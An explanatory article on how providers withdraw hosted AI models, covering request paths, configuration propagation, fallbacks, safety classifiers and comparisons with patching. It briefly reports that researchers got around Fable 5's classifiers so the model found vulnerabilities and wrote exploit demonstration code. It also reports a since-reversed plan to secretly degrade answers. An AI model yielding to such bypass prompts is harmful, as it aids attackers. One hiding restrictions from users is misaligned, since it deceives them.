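# Kill switches and instant withdrawal in centralised AI services

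## What it means to withdraw a hosted AI model

A hosted AI model runs on servers belonging to its developer or a company the developer has contracted, and people reach it over a network. Most users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reach them this way. Withdrawing a hosted model means ending access while people are still using it, for some or all users, temporarily or permanently. The provider can do this within minutes or hours, without users' involvement. On 12 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic withdrew two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after an order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order did not affect access to its other models.

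### From a question to an answer

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, together with software that does arithmetic on them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Training sets their values, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models. After that, anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Running it to produce an answer is called inference.

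When someone asks a chat application on a phone how long to boil an egg, the application acts as the client, the program on the user's side that sends requests and displays the replies. It sends the question to the provider, along with the name of the chosen model and a credential that identifies the account. The request arrives at the provider's API, or application programming interface, a set of rules by which one program can ask another for something. A business that builds its own product on the model also sends requests through an API, but without using the provider's chat window. The provider's systems check that the account may use the model, then pass the text to a machine that has the weights in memory. That machine performs inference, producing the answer a fragment at a time, and the fragments are sent back to the phone.

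After this exchange, the phone holds a few sentences about eggs but none of the model's weights, so it has to send each follow-up question to the server and wait for a reply.

Each use of a hosted model requires the provider's servers to process a request, so the provider withdraws the model by no longer processing requests for it. The provider doesn't have to recall anything from users, because they only received the model's answers, which they keep. An essay that the model drafted last week stays on the user's disk, and a program that it wrote still runs unless the program sends requests to the model.

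### Withdrawal and its neighbours

Several terms for stopping or changing a model sit close together, and people often use them loosely.

- Withdrawal ends access to a model already in use, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. (Product-safety law gives "withdrawal" and "recall" narrower meanings of its own.)
- A kill switch is a control, prepared in advance, that disables a model or a function quickly without changing its code. An engineer changes one setting, and a chatbot can no longer search the web.
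- A rollback puts an earlier version back into service. Tuesday's update gives worse answers, so on Wednesday the provider returns to Monday's version.
- A patch repairs software, and takes effect on each installed copy only when that copy gets the update. A phone maker fixes a flaw in March, and a phone that has lain in a drawer since February still has the flaw in June.
- Scheduled retirement is withdrawal on a date the provider has announced beforehand. Customers get six months' notice to move from an old model to its successor.
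- Deletion of weights destroys the copies themselves. The provider wipes its drives and its backups, and after that even the provider cannot run the model.

A kill switch is one way to withdraw a model, but a provider without one can still do so by clumsier methods, such as shutting down the machines. Withdrawal is final only if the provider deletes the weights. Otherwise, the provider still has them in storage and can restore access.

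Withdrawal depends on who runs the servers and who can make them stop answering. AI safety researchers also talk about shutdown when they ask whether a model would resist its operators' attempts to turn it off, but that is a separate question about the model's behaviour.

### How far a developer lets a model go

Developers choose whether to keep a model's weights on their own servers, and they have chosen differently. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts generative systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman was concerned with the general trade-off between sharing power and controlling risk. For each level, one can also ask what the developer could still shut off after release.

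| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example at first release | What the developer can still end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Google's Imagen | Everything, since there are no outside users |
| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system as each stage arrives | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months | Stages still to come, and any access that is still hosted |
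| Hosted | Use the model through the provider's own interface | Midjourney | All use |
| Cloud-based or API | Send requests from their own software | OpenAI's GPT-3 | All use |
| Downloadable | Run the model on their own hardware | Meta's OPT-175B | Only the service it runs itself |
| Fully open | Run the model, with its training data and code to hand | BigScience's BLOOM | Only the service it runs itself |

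Whether a provider can withdraw a model depends mainly on whether people use it through an API or download it, though for most other purposes the release options form a gradient, as Solaiman says. The same division applies to the updated range from Bengio and colleagues, which has seven levels, including one for customers who fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purposes) through an API. The providers of Claude 4 and GPT-5 can stop everyone from using them. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 have open weights, meaning that anyone can download them, and no one can roll back all the existing copies. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers post models for download, can remove the files. That deters casual users, but a determined user can look for a copy that someone else has stored or posted elsewhere.

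A developer can try to find a middle ground between hosting a model and releasing its weights by letting only approved people download them. Solaiman considers this technically unreliable, because the developer cannot see whether a recipient passes the weights on, but still of some use. A developer that plans a staged release can also lose control of the timing. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, intending to release the weights later, but they leaked twelve days after the hosted launch.

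A model can be both hosted and open-weight, because "hosted" describes how a particular user reaches the model and "open-weight" describes who can obtain its weights. A developer may publish a model's weights and also run a chat service on the same model. If the developer then closes the service, its own users lose access, but every other company with a copy of the model can keep running it.

### Structured access

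A year before Solaiman's gradient, Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) made the case for keeping models hosted. Shevlane observed that a trained model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect, copy and pass around, and a tool when run on the right computer. A developer who publishes the file hands over both. Under what Shevlane called structured access, the user gets the tool without the information needed to recreate it. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through a web page or an API.

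The arrangement needs two sorts of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop the user from altering the model or building another one like it. The second sort matters for withdrawal because a user who could rebuild the model would no longer need the provider's permission. Shevlane notes that a user might try to do this by training a new model on the old one's answers, and that a provider can defend against it by capping the number of queries a user can make.

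Shevlane arrived at structured access by considering the problems with publishing some information and withholding the rest. Microsoft researchers had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, and then they could do everything with it. No amount of information enabled only the good uses. Information also spreads beyond the people who first receive it, and the giver cannot take it back.

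The ability to withdraw a hosted model matters because developers are poor at predicting what a model will do in the world before people have it. They can release a hosted model, watch how it behaves, and retract a capability that turns out to be harmful. If they publish the weights, they have to take every precaution before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats the irreversibility of open-weight release as the reason those precautions matter so much.

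Shevlane acknowledges the objection that this centralises power in the hands of developers, and he gives two answers. First, governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, so that the company need not decide alone. Second, open release spreads less power than its defenders suppose, because it lets each person use the technology but gives them no say in how anyone else uses it. The second answer seems sound for misuse, but it is weaker for people who depend on the model, because a hosted service cannot offer them the freedom to keep running a copy.

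### Tethered appliances

Concern about products that their makers can change after the sale predates AI services. In *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2008) named such products "tethered appliances". They are easy to use and hard for their owners to alter, but their makers can change them remotely at any time. Zittrain's examples included video game consoles, iPhones and TiVo's digital video recorders. The maker of an old-fashioned toaster, by contrast, does not alter it after the sale. A tethered device is in effect rented, even when the buyer has paid for it in full.

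Zittrain worried most about who besides the maker might use the tether. If a maker can alter every unit it has sold, a court or government can order it to do so. A patent case had just shown how this could work. TiVo sued the satellite television company EchoStar in 2004 for building similar recording functions into its receivers, and a Texas jury found for TiVo. In August 2006 the court gave EchoStar thirty days to disable recording and playback in all but 192,708 of the infringing units already with customers, which meant millions of boxes in people's homes. EchoStar could do this without visiting those homes, because the boxes periodically checked its central server for new software and would receive an update that disabled the function.

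The order was on hold pending appeal when Zittrain wrote. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Federal Circuit Alters Test for Contempt in Patent Cases* reports that EchoStar later sent redesigned software to some of the receivers and left recording switched on, and that the trial court held it in contempt. An appeals court upheld that part of the ruling in 2011, according to Justia's case summary, *TiVo, Inc. v. EchoStar Corp* (2011). The companies settled within two weeks. IPWatchdog's *TiVo, DISH and EchoStar, The $500 Million Patent Settlement* (2011) reported that EchoStar and its sister company DISH Network agreed to pay $500 million and that the settlement dissolved the injunctions.

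Zittrain had also predicted that someone could make the same sort of cut in electronic books. About a year later, in July 2009, owners of Amazon's Kindle reader found that copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* had vanished from their devices and that Amazon had refunded the price. *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle* (Italie, 2009) reported Amazon's explanation that a third party without the rights had put the books in the Kindle store, and that Amazon had removed them when the rights holder complained. Justin Gawronski, a 17-year-old student who was reading *1984* for a class, sued. According to CBS News' *Amazon Agrees To Kindle Suit Settlement*, he said the deletion had made his notes on the book useless. Amazon kept the ability to delete books remotely, but settled by promising not to use it on Kindles in the United States, with exceptions. According to The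 Independent's *Amazon settles Kindle scrap with student*, these include a customer's consent, a failure to pay, a threat such as a computer virus, and a court order.

In both cases the maker had to reach a device in somebody else's possession. The recorder had to check in and accept the update, and the Kindle had to be on the wireless network that Amazon controlled. A device that stayed offline would have kept working, at least until it next connected. With a hosted model, the user has no copy to reach, so the provider can withdraw it by making a change on its own machines, and the user's next request fails.

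Zittrain also anticipated this toward the end of the same chapter, where he turned from devices to web-based software and used Google Maps as his example. Outside developers were building websites on Google's map data through an API. Google gave each developer a key and reserved the right to revoke it at any time, for any reason, or to end the whole service. Zittrain warned that people who relied on a web service might have no older version to go back to, whereas they could keep running an old program on their own computer long after its maker had lost interest in it.

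## How a provider switches off a model it hosts

Google could cut off a website built on its maps by revoking one key. The provider of a hosted model can do the same. It can also intervene at other points, because each request passes through several systems before it reaches the model.

### The path of a request

Suppose a translation firm in Lyon asks a model, through the provider's API, to put a contract into French. The request first reaches the network edge, the outermost servers of the provider or of a company it pays to handle traffic. The provider's software then authenticates the firm by checking its key, and looks up what the firm's account may use and which set of weights the model name in the request refers to. A router picks a data centre and a group of machines with spare capacity. An inference server there runs the model, and filters check the text for forbidden material, often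 both before and after the model runs. Providers arrange these steps differently, and some merge two or three, but the provider can stop a request at any of them.

| Point | Narrowest practical cut | Time after the order | What the firm sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network edge | A country or a range of internet addresses | Seconds | No connection, or a notice that the service does not cover its region |
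| Authentication | One key or one login | Seconds, or until an existing login expires | An invalid-key error, or the login page |
| Account permissions | One model or function for one customer | Seconds | A notice that the account lacks access |
| Model name | One version, for everyone | Seconds | A "not found" error, or another model's answer |
| Routing | One model in one region, or a share of its traffic | Seconds | An "overloaded" or "unavailable" error |
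| Inference servers | The machines running one model | Seconds to kill the program, minutes to let it finish | An answer that breaks off, then errors |
| Filters | One kind of request or answer | Seconds to change a setting, days or weeks to train a new filter | A refusal, sometimes partway through an answer |

These times are rough, and they assume that the provider can already get a new setting to all its servers in seconds.

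At the network edge, the provider can see little more than a user's internet address, so it can block a country but cannot easily exempt one customer inside it. Permissions and model names are the natural places to withdraw a model, because changing them doesn't affect other models.

Authentication can also delay a ban, because many services give the user a temporary pass at login and accept it until it expires, without checking each time whether the account is still in good standing. If passes last an hour, a banned user may keep using the service for most of an hour, unless a later step checks the account again.

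If a withdrawn model returns an "overloaded" error, it may receive more requests than it did when it worked, because customers' programs usually treat that error as temporary and try again. A plain notice that the model is unavailable avoids most of these retries.

Shutting down the inference servers works even if an earlier check has failed, because no machine then has the weights in memory. But it is slow to undo, since the provider has to load a very large file back onto each group of servers. A careful provider can first remove the model's name, which takes effect quickly, and then shut down the servers.

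### Fixed and moving names

A model's name can always refer to the same version, or it can refer to whatever the provider currently recommends, as a name ending in "latest" does. The name a customer sends is therefore separate from the model that answers. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, makes this distinction. When a request passes from one model to another, the response identifies the first by the name the customer sent and the second by its exact identifier.

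When customers' software requests a model by a moving name, the provider can roll back by pointing that name at an earlier version, and the software keeps running. Customers who have tested a product against one version tend to prefer a fixed name, because it always refers to that version. But when the provider withdraws the version, their requests fail until someone changes the name in their software.

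The provider also has to find every name that points to the version it wants to withdraw. If it repoints "latest" but forgets the version's fixed name, customers who chose the fixed name will keep using that version.

A provider can also offer the same weights under two names and switch off one while keeping the other available. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards and in who may use them. By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations while Fable 5 was still off.

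### One setting, thousands of servers

To make most of these cuts, an engineer changes a stored value, such as a model's status from "on" to "off", in the control plane. The control plane is the group of systems that control which models run, where, and for whom, and it is separate from the servers that answer requests. The new value then has to reach every server that checks it, a process called propagation. Large services keep a copy of the settings on each server and update the copies, because checking a central database for every request would be slow and a fault in the database would stop the whole service.

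*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes one of the largest such systems. Engineers saved changes in a central store. A program watching the store sent each change to a few lead machines, which passed it to hundreds of intermediate machines, and these notified a small helper program on each server. Three layers were enough to cover the company because each layer fed many machines in the next. Saving a change took about 5 seconds, picking it up from the store took another 5, and sending it to hundreds of thousands of servers on several continents took about 4.5.

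An update reached Facebook's servers in less than 15 seconds. Large files took longer, but a kill switch needs to send only a few bytes. As the company grew to millions of servers, a 5-megabyte file that changed often could take tens of seconds to spread, so Facebook built a replacement system with a target of under 5 seconds.

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, has a similar system called Quicksilver. *Introducing Quicksilver* (Plouviez) explains that updates are numbered consecutively, so a gap in the numbers reveals a lost update. A change reaches 90% of the servers within seconds, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025).

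A withdrawn model is still reachable if a tenth of the servers have the old setting. If each request went to a random server, a user who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In practice, a user's requests mostly go to the same nearby location, so some users would get through every time and others never would.

A server that has lost contact with the control plane may not receive the change. Cloudflare designed its data centres to keep serving in that state, Plouviez writes, and Facebook's programs likewise fell back on the copy saved on disk, however old it was. This is sensible for a website, but it means that a disconnected server would keep answering with a withdrawn model as long as users could reach it. The lag is hard to notice because the server otherwise looks healthy. Cloudflare measures it by writing a regular time signal at the top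 of the system and timing its arrival at each server. An AI provider could use the same method to confirm that a withdrawal had reached every machine.

Some data stores are slower by design. According to Cloudflare's documentation, a change in Workers KV, another of its products, may take 60 seconds or more to appear in other locations, because those locations keep using saved copies until the copies expire.

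Engineers seldom want a change to go everywhere at once, since a bad setting can take down a service as quickly as it spreads. They usually stage the rollout, sending the change first to a small group of servers, called a canary, while software compares their health with that of the rest before the change goes further. In the system that Tang and colleagues described, the canary took about ten minutes, roughly forty times as long as everything after it. Meta's *Limiting the Blast Radius* gives later figures for the same company. A change reaches all servers in a few seconds without stages, while more than 95% of changes take under 30 minutes with two stages of checks.

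Half an hour may be acceptable for a withdrawal, but staged checks could also stop it altogether. Meta's checks block a change if errors rise or if users suddenly post fewer likes and comments. Switching off a popular model would affect a provider's own figures in much the same way, so automatic checks would probably reject a deliberate withdrawal as an accident. Adding checks can also block harmless changes. Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* gives a hypothetical case in which a safe change passes three imperfect tests 86% of the time, but six only 23% of the time.

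A fast kill switch therefore needs a way around these checks. Meta allows this for some settings, and its engineers compare a delayed security setting to a front door that locks 20 minutes after you leave the house. But after two outages that began with instant changes, Cloudflare concluded that near-instant global change is useful but rarely necessary. In 2026 it reported that most of its internal configuration changes now go out gradually, with automatic reversal.

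A provider can follow both examples if it reserves the fast route for very few settings. An on/off switch is easier to test in advance than a new data file, and the provider can require a second person's approval to use the switch.

### How long a withdrawal takes

The time to withdraw a model is the sum of four parts:

*time to withdraw = detection + decision + propagation + draining*

Detection lasts until someone notices the problem, and the decision stage lasts until someone with the authority orders the model switched off. Propagation runs from the change in the control plane until the last server receives it. Draining is the time the servers then take to finish or abandon the requests they had accepted.

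The time draining takes depends on how long answers take to finish. A model that writes 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second needs ten minutes for an answer of 30,000 tokens. If propagation takes 15 seconds and the provider lets every such answer finish, the withdrawal may take up to ten minutes and 15 seconds. It may take slightly less because the first servers to receive the change start draining while others are still waiting for it. If the provider cuts answers off, the withdrawal takes about 15 seconds. Detection and decision can take days, and faster propagation does not shorten them.

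When a provider retires a model for ordinary reasons, it has no reason to interrupt responses in progress. If it withdraws a model because of a dangerous capability, it may not want to wait ten minutes for them to finish, which would leave customers with incomplete essays or programs. Filters that stop an answer midway create the same problem, and in that case Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text, although it still charges for it. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reported that running sessions began to fail on 12 June, which would mean that Anthropic did not wait for them to end, but the article gives no source for this detail.

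When a provider switches off a model, some work is still waiting in a queue. Providers sell cheaper processing to customers who can wait. A shop, for example, might submit 50,000 product reviews in the evening and collect the summaries the next day. If the provider checks permissions only when it accepts the job, the withdrawn model may keep processing the reviews all night. The provider has to check again as each request leaves the queue. It must also decide whether to cancel the remaining reviews, hold them in case the model comes back, or send them to another model.

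Many customers store a model's replies to common questions to avoid paying for them twice, and these replies can stay in use after the model is withdrawn. A shop's chatbot, for example, may keep giving a withdrawn model's explanation of the returns policy for weeks. The provider can clear its own stored answers but cannot access the customer's. Providers also save a model's intermediate calculations on long prompts, to avoid repeating them when a conversation continues. When a request moves to a different model, that model has to process the prompt from scratch, and Anthropic gives customers a credit to cover the extra cost.

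Agents are harder to stop cleanly. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a model and carries out the steps the model proposes, such as editing files or running commands. The program often runs on the customer's machine, with only the model on the provider's servers. When the provider withdraws the model, the agent stops at its next call, but anything it has already started keeps running. A script it launched to copy a database will finish, because the script doesn't need the model. A cloud machine it rented keeps costing money. If the agent was halfway through converting a company's records to a new format, some are left in the old format.

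The agent may stop only briefly if the customer has set up a second model as a backup, because it can switch to that model and continue from the notes and files the first one left. A provider that also hosts the agent's workspace can shut that down too, but if the agent runs on a customer's laptop, the provider can only cut off new answers from the model.

### Refusing and substituting

When a request arrives for a model that has been switched off, the provider can refuse it or have another model answer. If the provider refuses, the customer's product breaks, but the customer knows why. Using another model keeps the product running, though the answers may be worse, or different in ways nobody has tested.

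When Anthropic's safety filters block an API request, the API returns a refusal by default. The refusal arrives as a successful response labelled "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". A customer's program that checks only for errors could therefore mistake an empty answer for a real one.

Customers can also arrange a fallback by naming up to three other models or accepting the one Anthropic recommends. The response then identifies the model that answered and normally marks where it took over. If a filter stops a streamed answer midway, the second model continues from the first one's text. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic tries to send requests in that conversation straight to the second model, because it assumes the first would refuse again.

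Under these rules, the fallback operates only when a safety filter blocks a request. If the first model is overloaded or its server fails, the customer gets the error. A business that wants to keep running when a provider withdraws a whole model therefore needs its own software that switches models on other errors too.

Users can miss a model substitution even when the provider discloses it. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when people tested Fable 5 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the tool recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. Testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task.

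Anthropic at first chose to hide its intervention on one topic, building frontier AI models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the system card, the technical document published with Fable 5. According to the card, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective on requests about this topic without telling the user, for instance by altering the prompt or the model's internal workings, and would not hand them to another model. Ready, who runs a small travel app and trains AI components for it, objected that a developer who got bad advice could not tell whether the model had made a mistake or been restricted.

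Anthropic gave way within two days of the launch and said it would send such requests visibly to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard, which was that people can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust, whereas the company could aim a hidden one more narrowly and have it ready sooner. That reasoning is somewhat persuasive when the concern is an attacker, who learns from every refusal, but it carries little weight in a general withdrawal. Customers who know about the change can test the replacement, and if the provider said nothing, outsiders couldn't check that it had withdrawn the model at all.

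### Whom a switch can single out

A provider can aim a switch at particular users or uses only by attributes it knows. Facebook could divide its users finely with Gatekeeper, its tool for turning features on and off, because it knew a lot about them. Tang and colleagues list conditions such as a user's country, language, device and number of friends, and whether the user works for Facebook. Engineers could combine hundreds of these conditions, show a new feature to 5% of the users in one region, and disable it at once if it caused problems. They could not have selected users by blood group, because Facebook had no record of it.

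An AI provider typically knows a customer's account, payment method and internet address, and the text they send. Each is an imperfect guide to what the provider or a government wants to know.

An account ban stops only that account, and the person behind it may open another with a different email address and payment card. The provider can ask for identity documents, but this takes honest users' time and reduces their privacy. A ban can also cut off people who did nothing wrong. If a software company serves ten thousand customers through one key, revoking the key cuts off all of them, and the provider may be unable to tell which of them caused the trouble.

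Regional blocks rely on internet addresses, which show roughly where a user is. A user can get around them with a virtual private network, which relays traffic through another country, while a customer on a business trip may lose access. Location is also a poor guide to citizenship, since a French engineer working in Chicago has a Chicago internet address. In June 2026 Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could not apply an order about foreign nationals only to them.

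A provider can block requests by topic without knowing anything about the user. But people can ask for the same thing for opposite reasons. A question about a flaw in a web server may come from someone who wants to exploit it or from the person whose job is to fix it.

### Fable 5's safety classifiers

Anthropic's main tool for blocking by topic is the classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and flags those that look dangerous. Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 with visible classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using the model's answers to train a competing one). When they flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

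In biology and chemistry, Anthropic made the restrictions deliberately broad, and most requests went to Opus 4.8 whether or not they were harmful. In cybersecurity it distinguished more finely between requests, as Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. Fable 5 is supposed to block requests for ransomware and other plainly prohibited work. It also blocks high-risk work with legitimate uses, such as penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. Anthropic considers scanning public systems lower-risk and does not aim to block it entirely, and it treats writing secure code and repairing flaws as benign.

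The classifiers appear to work well on ordinary cyber requests. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 in tests of cyber skills because the classifiers pass the work to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the same model with the cyber safeguards lifted, scores far higher on tests such as writing code to exploit flaws.

Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got around the classifiers and led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Their report led to the June suspension. Over about the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks this technique in over 99% of cases.

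The figure applies to one technique and does not measure how many others exist or how often they succeed. Blocking 99% of attempts also does not mean stopping 99% of attackers, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

That success might not help an attacker much. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to be useful, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, and a hundred near-identical attempts from one account would be good grounds for a ban.

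The new classifier flags more harmless requests than the old one during routine coding and debugging, partly by design. Anthropic sets its classifiers to flag requests that are probably harmless but resemble harmful ones, so that an attacker who gets past the outer boundary has still not reached anything dangerous. It calls this zone a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

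Because attackers are rare among users, most alarms are likely to be false. If the classifiers flag 5% of a million sessions, and one session in ten thousand is harmful, then at most 100 of the 50,000 flagged sessions are harmful. The other 49,900 are switched to a weaker model unnecessarily. The true share of harmful sessions may be quite different, but most alarms would be correct only if it were far higher. With a fallback, a user who triggers a false alarm still gets an answer, though of lower quality.

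Anthropic's billing rules hint at where its classifiers block requests by mistake. When a classifier blocks a request before any answer begins, the company charges for it in three categories, including biology, where it measured few false alarms as of September 2026. It does not charge for cyber refusals, which it has also tried to reduce. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, hands cyber requests to Opus 4.8 less often than Fable 5 does.

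A provider can also cut false alarms by knowing more about the user. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to vetted organisations that defend important software. A penetration tester at one of these organisations can get help that Fable 5 would refuse, because Anthropic has checked who the tester is and relies less on guessing their intent.

### Switching a model back on

A provider can reverse any of these measures as long as it keeps the weights. If the inference servers are still running, restoring a model's name takes as long as removing it did. If the provider has reassigned the machines to run other models, it must first free some and load the weights again.

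In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it could offer past models again. The company describes keeping the weights as low-cost. Serving models is expensive because the cost grows roughly in line with the number of models on offer, which is why Anthropic retires models that still have devoted users.

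Even a retired model can remain available to some users. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, through the API, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

The promise is a company policy, which Anthropic could change and which would end with the company. When a provider withdraws a model because it is dangerous, keeping such a promise also means guarding the weights as closely as before, because thieves can copy them from storage as well as from a running server.

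## How withdrawal differs from patching installed software

A provider can withdraw a hosted model from its own machines, but a patch protects an installed copy of a program only after somebody updates that copy.

### The path of a patch

In 2014 a flaw called Heartbleed put a large share of the world's websites at risk. It was in OpenSSL, a free code library that many web servers use to encrypt traffic. Its Heartbeat function let a computer check that the other end of a connection was still there by sending a short message and getting it back. The sender stated the message's length, and OpenSSL did not check that it was correct. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back about that much of the server's memory, which might hold passwords or encryption keys.

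According to *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, Neel Mehta of Google found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL on 21 March, and Google patched its own servers that day. Google told OpenSSL's developers on 1 April, and they released a repaired version on 7 April. Everyone else who ran an affected server then had to get the new version, check that it worked with their other software, install it, and restart the programs that used it, because a running program keeps the old code in memory.

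| Step | Who has to act for a patch | Does it depend on someone other than the vendor? | Withdrawing a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Whoever finds the flaw | Often | The same |
| Repair | The vendor, or the maintainers of code it borrowed | Sometimes | Not needed |
| Release | The vendor, then any company that ships the code in its own product | Often | The provider changes a setting |
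| Download | The owner of each machine | Yes | Not needed |
| Testing | The owner | Yes | Not needed |
| Installation | The owner | Yes | Not needed |
| Restart | The owner | Yes | The provider finishes or cuts off running answers |

Owners test patches because a patch can break something else. Dumitraș (2015), a computer scientist who studies patching, describes this as a conflict between security and reliability, because an updating system should leave attackers little time to exploit a flaw but also avoid breaking other software on the machine. A hospital that can take its records system down only on Sunday nights may leave a known flaw unpatched all week.

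Google also came closer to withdrawal by turning off the Heartbeat function on its servers, starting at least 12 days before Heartbleed became public. Hardly anyone used the function, so other operators could have done without it too, but OpenSSL had no setting for turning it off. They would have had to rebuild the library from source, which was probably more work than installing the patch.

### When no repair exists yet

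Owners can install a patch only after someone has written it, and in 2026 AI models were finding flaws much faster than people repaired them. Anthropic's public dashboard shows that by 2 November its Claude models had found 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic and its partner security firms had reported 5,087 of these to the software's maintainers, who had released patches for 629, about 12% of those reported. Anthropic adds that a released patch may not be widely installed.

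Some of the reports are mistaken. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without having an outside firm check them. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because many reported findings were duplicates. VulnCheck, a security company, had already pointed out that the ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. But even if half of the 5,087 reports were worthless, maintainers would have patched only about a quarter of the rest. Checking and fixing take time, and VulnCheck writes that both vendors' security teams and open-source maintainers describe being overwhelmed with reports.

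The provider of a hosted model does not have to wait for a patch. It can switch the model off before anyone understands what went wrong, and look for the cause afterwards.

### How quickly people install patches

Durumeric and colleagues measured how quickly operators patched Heartbleed. They repeatedly scanned the million most popular websites, and every eight hours they scanned a fresh 1% sample of public internet addresses. Their scanner sent a malformed Heartbeat request that only a vulnerable server would answer, and the answer exposed no private memory.

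"The Matter of Heartbleed" estimated that 24–55% of the popular sites that used encryption were vulnerable at first. Two days after the bug was announced, the figure was 11.5%, and by 4 June it was 3.1%. The hundred most popular sites had all patched within 48 hours. Most of the later decline came in the first two weeks, after which the share of vulnerable sites barely fell. The scanner missed between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers, so the true figures were slightly higher.

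Errata Security's *300k vulnerable to Heartbleed two months later* (2014) reported even slower patching after the first month. Scans found about 600,000 vulnerable systems just after Heartbleed was announced, 300,000 a month later, and 309,197 a month after that. Errata Security concluded that people had stopped even trying to patch.

Some of those people may not have known they had anything to patch. Durumeric and colleagues found the flaw in printers, firewalls, security cameras and a pizza restaurant's till system. Three weeks after the announcement, they began writing to the operators of still-vulnerable servers, contacting one group before the other to compare the two. Operators who had been warned were 47% more likely to patch.

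Personal computers were patched more slowly. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues (2015) used five years of data from 8.4 million Windows machines with Symantec's security software to track 1,593 flaws in ten common programs, including web browsers, Adobe Reader and Microsoft Word. For each group of flaws, they estimated how the share of unpatched machines fell over time. The median time to patch half of the vulnerable machines was 45 days, compared with 18 days among security analysts.

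For 77% of the flaws, patching began within a week of the flaw becoming public, so the vendors were not the main cause of the delay. But typically no more than 14% of machines had the patch when attackers' tools for exploiting a flaw appeared. A machine could also hold several copies of the same flawed code. Adobe Reader, for example, came with its own copy of the Flash player, so a user who had updated Flash in the browser might still have the old version inside Reader.

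These studies are more than ten years old, but patching is still slow in the newest large set of figures, which comes from Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. The figures cover a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. According to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026), Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they had fully repaired only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43.

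Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) gives the curve behind Verizon's report, showing how many cases were still open at set times after CISA listed the flaw. Each case is one flaw on one machine. Qualys, which sells software that finds and patches flaws, supplied Verizon with records of 527.3 million cases from the latest year.

| Days after listing | Still open, 2024 | Still open, 2025 |
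|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 5.1% | 9.0% |

Qualys also found that the median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it was 9 days. This isn't directly comparable with Verizon's median of 43 days, because Qualys measures each machine separately and leaves out those that haven't been patched yet, whereas Verizon measures the time until patching is complete. A company with 500 laptops could patch most of them in 9 days and still be looking for the last few a month later.

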